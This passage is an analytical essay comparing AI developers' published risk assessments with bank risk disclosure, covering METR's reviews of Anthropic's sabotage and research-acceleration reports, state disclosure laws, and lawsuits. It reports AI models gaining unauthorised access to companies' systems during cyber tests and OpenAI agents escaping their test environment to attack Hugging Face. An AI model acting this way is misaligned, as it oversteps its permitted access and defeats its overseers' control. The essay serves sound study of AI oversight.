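METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing Anthropic employees who hadn't seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These estimates mattered because part of the case for safety was that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than its predecessors.

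An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic fixed its report in the meantime. METR warned that it had taken many answers on trust and that its process would not withstand a developer trying to game it. These weaknesses mattered less for Opus 4, which METR considered too limited to pose much risk, than they would for a stronger model.

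### The survey of sixteen employees

By early 2026 Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, but less evidence about the limits of its abilities. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

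METR dropped some of its objections after Anthropic privately sent it more information. METR marked where this had happened, but the public report did not include the information. Anthropic also told METR that one published experiment had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 would probably score lower than reported. That error had made the model look more dangerous, so it didn't favor Anthropic, but it made METR slightly more worried about unnoticed mistakes in the other experiments.

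The most critical review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), came in May. It covers the February report's chapter on AI that carries out research and development (R&D) on its own and so might speed up dangerous technologies, including AI itself. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as very low. Because its models had come close to the maximum score on most of its tests of autonomous work, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

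The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same reassuring result. Bank investors would learn just as little from a template that only separated borrowers with a probability of default (PD) above 50% from those below it.

Sixteen people are also a small sample. If one in ten of the relevant staff had thought the model met the threshold, a random group of 16 would have included none of them about 19% of the time. The form's wording wasn't likely to encourage worried answers either, since the introduction to the question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

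Even so, five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure. But a company that double-checks only the worrying answers will correct only the mistakes that overstate the risk.

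One of the five didn't directly answer the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, counting the missing answer as a "no". METR proposed the more accurate statement that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't directly answer.

Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research also had a gap that no survey could fill. METR replied that AI might speed up progress dramatically long before full automation, for example by running and analysing every experiment while humans only chose the direction.

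METR said it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had had only the report's evidence. It accepted the rating because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from public use when it wrote the assessment. So the rating was apparently right, but the evidence in Anthropic's report didn't establish it. A bank that has halved its probability-of-default estimates is in a similar position after a year with few defaults.

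Anthropic had seen METR's list of disagreements in March and a draft of the review in April. METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey, so it published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that anticipated the changes. It advised people to read the first.

### Just under two, August 2026

In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it had added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration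 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was accurate for an estimate of 1.97, but it would have been equally accurate for 1.2. A suspicious reader could have narrowed this down with the logic of Grossman's apple seller. Anthropic would have had a reason to write "not yet by a factor of 1.5" if it honestly could, so its estimate was probably close to 2. That reader would have come very near the private estimate, but still wouldn't have known that Anthropic thought the real figure might be above 2. Trade secrets are a poor excuse for not writing "roughly two", which would have helped competitors hardly more than "less than two" did.

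METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, said more firmly that a threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

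METR published this review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July. If progress had really doubled in speed, the models improved in that time as much as they would have in more than seven months at the earlier pace. Even a review that is quick by the standards of bank supervision can assess models that the developer has already replaced.

### The November assessment

On the same day, METR published its own broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

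Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

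When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain that figure was.

In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for a training run, and may learn nothing from the experiments. The gap between 12 and 2 is also a good reason to be wary of a risk assessment that relies on staff impressions.

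METR's findings differed from what the public could infer partly because of unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could make a case that ability jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. That case is hard to maintain once the internal models are included. A bank would create the same problem if it left its newest loans out of its published default figures.

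### Redaction statements and who controls the evidence

METR begins its reviews with a redaction statement on whether the developer removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. These statements show how the terms changed and how Anthropic used its rights under them.

| METR's review | What Anthropic could do before publication | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Check the text for confidential information | Changed nothing |
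| May 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto the review | Made no redactions |
| October 2026, on misalignment | Redact any part or veto the review | Made no redactions |
| November 2026, on acceleration | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A veto over publication can bias the public record even if the developer never uses it, because reviewers may soften a draft to get it published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic had also let METR announce in the spring that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never come out.

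The November redactions were far more extensive. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but found some of the withheld material hard to describe without revealing it. METR repeated Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

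Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, as agreeing with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledging that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This defence is more plausible for research acceleration than for most risks, since evidence that AI has doubled the pace of research is likely to hint at how it did so. But it also means that the more AI accelerates a developer's research, and so the greater the risk, the more reason the developer has for secrecy. Heavy redaction might therefore be a warning sign, but outsiders can't rely on it, because a developer might also redact heavily out of habit.

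A redaction statement covers only material removed from a report, so an assessment with no redactions can still omit important facts. In March, Anthropic had cut five passages from its sabotage report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and thought that publishing them wouldn't have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. It did not assess whether the report should have included information that Anthropic had shared only in correspondence. The research chapter METR reviewed in May had no redactions, but it relied heavily on an unpublished survey and other internal evidence.

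According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic does not pay METR for its assessment, although it gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Banks, by contrast, pay their own auditors. But METR depends on Anthropic for access. In the November assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. The October review was even lighter, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

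More access would not have settled every question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR found that even Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing developers is somewhat premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly show to be true or false.

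### Errors that nobody had noticed

Preparing evidence for a reviewer can expose mistakes before the reviewer sees it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

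The fourth incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Neither Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from that model nor METR's March review could take the incident into account, even though METR had inside access, because nobody inside the company had found it yet.

Anthropic also had to revise a February risk rating. It runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover a large set of contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August and, as ai.rud.is points out, retroactively worsened the rating. METR had not reviewed the February chapters on chemical and biological weapons, so its agreement with other parts of the report gave readers no assurance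 about those chapters.

### What a careful public reader could have caught

| Problem | Visible in public documents? |
|---|---|
| Ruling out full automation of research doesn't rule out dramatic acceleration | Yes |
| Anthropic assumed, without an explicit argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Yes |
| Five of 16 employees first gave a more worrying answer | Yes, in the model's system card |
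| The lowest answer on the survey was "less than 50%" | No |
| One employee never answered, and Anthropic counted a "no" | No |
| A published experiment had methodological problems | No |
| Anthropic thought its research might already be more than twice as fast | No |

The problems a public reader could have caught are mostly gaps in the argument, while the hidden ones mostly concern how Anthropic produced its evidence. Careful readers did find gaps in the argument. *wunan's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a complaint that an Anthropic system card gave very little evidence against imminent acceleration, since all its tests of AI research were close to saturation and heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2. A sensible reply in the discussion was that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR made both points about the February report, but it had seen the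 questionnaire and could say what was wrong with it.

Bank investors were in much the same position when a bank changed its model and its risk weights fell. But METR can name the company it is criticising, while Plosser and Santos could not name the fifteen banks they studied.

### Other developers

There is much less evidence of this kind for other companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act outside their developers' control. According to its redaction statement, the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But METR was making its own assessment, not comparing each company's published claims with the private evidence behind them.

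METR has also examined individual OpenAI models. It used a checklist of assurances for its evaluation of GPT-5, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. These evaluations provide useful evidence about risk by testing what a model can do, but they are not line-by-line reviews of the developer's argument.

Almost all the known errors in published AI risk assessments are in Anthropic's, because Anthropic has let an outsider look for them most often. A developer that publishes a short report and shows nobody the evidence will have fewer errors on record, even if its report is more optimistic.

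## Who can act on what AI developers publish

In November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about how safely it tested its models. The suit is probably the strongest action anyone has taken over a developer's published safety statements.

Bank creditors are supposed to act earlier, because they have money at stake and can raise the bank's funding costs. Few readers of AI developers' disclosures are in that position. State officials see only part of the evidence, although they can punish developers. Investors can withhold money but would bear only part of the harm.

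### What the disclosure laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to companies that develop advanced models and have yearly revenue of at least $500 million. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

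Each developer chooses its own thresholds, tests and format. This resembles Pillar 3 in 2004, when banks had a list of subjects to cover but no common templates.

Some of the most useful information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its own models internally. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The change matters because unreleased models were one reason METR's view of Anthropic differed from the public's.

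A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could check the redactions later.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception protects honest mistakes, which is sensible when the science is so uncertain. But it also protects much optimistic modelling, because a developer that sincerely prefers the more convenient of two defensible estimates probably hasn't broken any rule.

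The penalties are small. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025) sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum was once $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, so the largest fine for one violation would cost it a little over an hour's cash flow. A bank can face larger financial consequences from its supervisor. In the earlier example of a bank with 20 billion of loans, correcting a probability of default (PD) from 0.5% to 1% would require it to hold about 360 million more capital.

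New York and Illinois have adopted laws on the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins lists the dates and penalties for the Illinois law.

| Law | Applies from | Yearly outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
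| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | From 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a step from transparency to verification. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied, so the audit has the same limit as an audit of a Pillar 3 report. It should catch a promised assessment that the developer never did, but it may miss one that was too optimistic.

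Illinois developers must also send the state regular summaries of their internal-use assessments and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes a separate disclosure statement that developers must keep on file with the state. Failing to file it, or to correct false information in it, can cost up to $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

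The EU relies more on developers reporting privately to the regulator. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send their safety frameworks and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and publish only summaries, and only when needed to deal with the risks. Under the Act, developers can be fined for giving misleading answers to the regulator's requests for information. The maximum fine for a developer with sales of €20 billion would be €600 million, which is much closer to what a bank risks by misleading its supervisor.

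Companies may also challenge disclosure laws in court. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to reveal what data they trained their models on. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". SB 53 is less open to this objection because it mostly requires summaries and allows redactions, but both also make the disclosures less useful to readers.

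### The missing risk tiers

The first prominent test of SB 53 concerns promises that OpenAI made in its framework. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework, which commits it to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each kind, OpenAI is to place the model in one of three tiers, each of which requires certain safeguards. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, notes that OpenAI wrote the framework with both SB 53 and the EU code in mind.

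In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the reports on these models contained no tiers and no sections matching the four categories.

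OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest cyber risk rating. OpenAI called the older policy the foundation of its approach and said the newer one explained how its practices met specific legal requirements.

For cyber risk, this suggests the dispute is mostly about labels, since readers did get an assessment, and it was alarming. The reply is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. If OpenAI never assessed that risk, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assessed the risk but kept the results private, it still had to explain why the public summary was missing. It may have covered the risk in its confidential filings to the state, but outsiders can't check that.

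OpenAI had faced a similar accusation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with a high rating for cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called the wording of its Preparedness Framework "ambiguous". OpenAI said the framework required extra safeguards only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. OpenAI may well have meant that, but a bank can't settle a dispute over a capital rule by explaining what it meant the rule to require, because regulators write the rules.

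By early December, California had apparently announced no penalty under SB 53 in either case. Even if the state upheld three alleged violations, the penalty could not exceed $3 million.

The Midas Project could make its complaint without inside access. OpenAI had named four categories and three tiers, so the Midas Project could compare the framework with the model reports. The European Banking Authority similarly found blank cells in banks' mandatory templates. Outsiders are good at noticing that something is missing, but if OpenAI had put Astra in tier one for loss of control, the Midas Project would have found it much harder to show that Astra belonged in tier two.

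The case also gives developers a reason to promise less. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer worried about another complaint could replace its tiers with a promise to assess risks "as appropriate", which would make it almost impossible to show that the developer had broken its promise. Common templates set by a regulator would remove this option.

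### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents left their test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the state said the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026). Legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. This excludes many near misses, which are the incidents a regulator could learn from with the least harm done. After the attack, OpenAI argued that the rules should go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026).

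State attorneys general used other powers. A coalition demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California announced an investigation and sued OpenAI two months later, on 16 November. The suit relies on two general laws, one against unfair competition and the other against public nuisance (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

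The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses OpenAI's published assurances against it. OpenAI had told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control. The state alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has yet tested these claims. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major developer has, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

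California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. That would be a much heavier penalty than a $1 million fine. It would also show that published safety statements can have some effect even if no investor reads them, because a court can hold the company to them. But the state sued after the damage was done, while a bank supervisor can order a correction earlier, when a model's record looks poor.

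The state's account of its investigation also shows how little information an outsider may get by subpoena. OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages in response to subpoenas. A bank supervisor, by contrast, would already have the data behind the bank's models.

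California once had power over OpenAI more like a bank supervisor's. OpenAI needed the state not to object to its corporate restructuring in 2025, and in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General announced that the state had used the negotiations to win concessions on safety. A company is most willing to make concessions when it wants an approval. The restructuring gave California one such opportunity, while bank supervisors get one whenever a bank needs a model approved.

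*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of SB 53 with more than a dozen contributors, is more hopeful about the law. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. On this view, the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they know the most about the technology, and government bodies check their claims. The review accepts that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information on serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research.

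This is a fair case for the law as a first step, but so far SB 53 has provided much more trust than verification. Expertise is also scarce. Since working on the review, contributors have taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the companies' confidential reports.

### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, which gave it many readers with money at stake. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), which American companies file before such a sale, is dated 26 October. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's listing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They include a warning of "catastrophic or existential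 risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The length is less impressive than it looks, because a company lists risk factors partly to protect itself from lawsuits. It has good reason to mention a risk but little reason to say how likely it is. Ortutay quotes a passage about models developing too fast for adequate safety measures, and the consequences it lists include regulation, damage to Anthropic's reputation and harm to "our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing gives little space to the risks to everyone else, and argues for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger.

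Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, a process often called recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reported on 2 November that Anthropic expected future models might soon reach the threshold but said its current ones had not. The most informative disclosure came on 10 November, when the company said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows for this because either an observed or an expected acceleration counts.

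Five days earlier, METR had published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Outsiders can't tell whether that finding, new evidence of Anthropic's own, or cautious lawyers prompted the change. Lawyers would have had reason to be cautious. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement, and the company generally can't defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith. SB 53 does allow that defence. A securities filing may therefore be a more reliable source of bad news than a safety report, at least when the news matters to shareholders.

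It would be natural to look at the share price next, but it reveals very little about how investors judged the risk.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met its acceleration threshold |
| 18 November | The Center for AI Safety releases a statement calling Anthropic unsafe |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading and close 17% above the offer price |

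All the safety news came before the shares had a market price, so nobody can calculate an abnormal return for it. The offer price already reflected whatever investors had made of the news. The 17% rise means that buyers on the first day valued the company above that price, not that investors had dismissed the warnings.

Later price movements won't be much easier to interpret. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week, as Terrats (2026) reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, and by 4 December they stood about 45% above it. If a share typically moves by 6% a day for unrelated reasons, a reaction to one safety report would have to be about 12% to stand out. Studies of banks could average over many reports from many banks, but only a few AI developers have listed shares, and some of those earn most of their money from other businesses.

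A share price reaction would also be ambiguous. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Shareholders may take news that the company has reached its acceleration threshold as a sign that the plan is working, so an increase in risk could raise the share price.

When investors value an AI developer, they count only the harm that reaches the company. Suppose a developer worth 500 billion has a 1% chance of causing 5 trillion of damage next year. The expected damage is 50 billion, but the shareholders can't lose more than 500 billion, so they should subtract at most 5 billion from the company's value. If courts would make the company pay only 50 billion, they should subtract only half a billion. The other 49.5 billion falls on people who may own no shares. Bank creditors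 also ignore some of the damage that a banking crisis does to others, but they do bear losses from an optimistic loan model if the bank fails. An AI developer's investors are more like creditors with a government guarantee, because someone else bears most of the loss.

Even investors who cared about the wider harm would have little influence over Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, its founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, so other shareholders can sell but can't easily replace the managers. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand before the sale, so it can ignore its investors for longer than Northern Rock could ignore its lenders. Northern Rock had to renew some of its borrowing every few months, which gave those lenders powerful and rather dangerous influence over it. Anthropic can't ignore its investors forever, though. Mowshowitz puts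 its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more.

### Risk disclosure under securities law

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes strengthening investors' position through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The proposal is modelled on a 2023 rule that requires listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If an event is uncertain, courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

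Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to explain which AI risks and incidents are material, add an item for AI incidents to the form companies use for urgent news, and require a yearly section on how each company manages its AI. Standard machine-readable tags would let analysts compare companies, much as the Basel Committee hopes to do with Pillar 3. Strauss and colleagues also want the SEC to prosecute misleading claims, and Congress to close exemptions that let very large companies stay private. Anthropic's listing has since brought it into the SEC's disclosure system without that last change, but private developers remain outside it.

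To show that the current rules are too weak, they collected 7,856 urgent-news filings about AI from 1,741 companies, covering November 2022 to September 2025. An AI model classified those with readable text as positive (4,952, or two thirds), negative (1,367) or neutral (1,121). Most of the filings concerned commercial deals and financial results, and few mentioned safety. Amazon made the most filings of any large technology company, but only 14.

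So companies use the form mainly to announce good news, as Milgrom's theory of selective disclosure would predict. Nobody knows how many material AI incidents there were, so the amount of bad news companies held back is unknown. A company may also have filed little about risk because it had little to report.

The proposal would help most with incidents that cost the company money. A failed model that mispriced a bank's loans would clearly qualify. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face might have qualified if OpenAI had been a listed company, because it was likely to bring lawsuits. Most of the 80 or more other losses of control might not, if they did no lasting damage to OpenAI's business. Strauss and colleagues deliberately tie reporting to business effects instead of to what a model can do, which makes their rule easier to enforce. But a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk is mostly about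 what its models could do, before they have had any effect. A small chance of ruining the company could still count as material under the courts' test, if the company admitted the chance was real.

### Insurers, customers and employees

Insurers resemble bank creditors more than shareholders do. They gain nothing extra if a risky model succeeds, they pay when something goes wrong, and they can raise the premium or refuse cover in advance. However, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in its amended filing that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. Insurers also limit what they will pay. An insurer that covers the first 500 million of losses has a good reason to study accidents costing 100 million, but it would pay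 the same 500 million whether an accident cost 1 billion or 1 trillion. There seems to be no public case of an insurer making a developer change a model or a risk assessment.

Customers could also respond by moving their business elsewhere, as Credit Suisse's depositors did, but no large customer appears to have left because of a published risk assessment. Most customers have little reason to act on one. A depositor's savings depend on the bank's survival, while a company that uses an AI model to write software would suffer about as much from an AI catastrophe if it were not a customer.

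Employees can know far more than any of these groups. Creditors never see the questionnaire that bank staff fill in to produce an estimate. SB 53 gives employees of AI developers a protected way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on any investigation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Legislators removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill. California has already used employees' warnings in its complaint, which quotes current and former OpenAI staff on "a meaningful risk" that fast progress leads to a catastrophic loss of control. But employees depend on the company for their pay, and often own shares that lose value if people heed their warnings.

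### Campaigners

Campaigners have no money at stake in a developer, so they need to persuade someone who does or who has legal power over it. The Midas Project addressed its complaint to California's Attorney General. Another group's *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades OpenAI on the promises it made to the state in 2025, concluded that the company had met the minimum requirements for control by its nonprofit parent, but not their intent. OpenAI had agreed to add a director to the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the company's, and it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. An enforceable promise with a deadline seems to have worked here, at least in getting OpenAI to do what the promise literally required.

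The Center for AI Safety tried to reach a wider audience with a statement, released on 18 November, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people, including prominent scientists, signed it within a week. Its organisers objected that Anthropic was racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about, and that it had dropped earlier commitments to pause unilaterally. The share sale went ahead the next day and raised about $81 billion. The statement may still influence legislators or the company's staff, but it had no visible effect on investors.

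In November four campaign groups, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. They want a court order and rely heavily on the developers' own warnings. The complaint cites Anthropic's statement about insurance, the estimate by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity.

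A bank that publishes an unusually cautious probability of default (PD) can at least hope that careful creditors will reward it. If an AI developer publishes a frank warning, its opponents can quote the warning against it, and its lawyers may advise it to write less next time. Publishing less wouldn't clearly protect a developer from this suit, though, because the groups are asking for an order against all five companies, including those that have published much less about their risks than Anthropic has.

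## What a published AI risk assessment would need to contain

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that neither term has a strict definition, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic's estimate rose from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 0.1% to 1%. Any supervisor would require a bank to give its probability of default (PD) as a number.

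Bank disclosures suggest nine items that would make such a rating easier to check. Developers already publish versions of several, but apparently none publishes all nine.

### A number and the assumptions behind it

For each threat, a developer could publish a probability or a range, and define the event and the period as strictly as banks define a default within a year. For example, it might estimate a 0.05% to 0.2% chance that one of its models will cause more than $1 billion of damage in the next twelve months. Readers could compare that range with the developer's previous one and with other developers' figures, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

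No leading developer seems to publish such a figure, although Anthropic can define terms precisely. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold each year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year, the equivalent of two years' normal progress.

Anthropic's August report also splits misalignment risk into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. A bank similarly multiplies probability of default by loss given default. Anthropic rates its factors in words, and Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can measure them.

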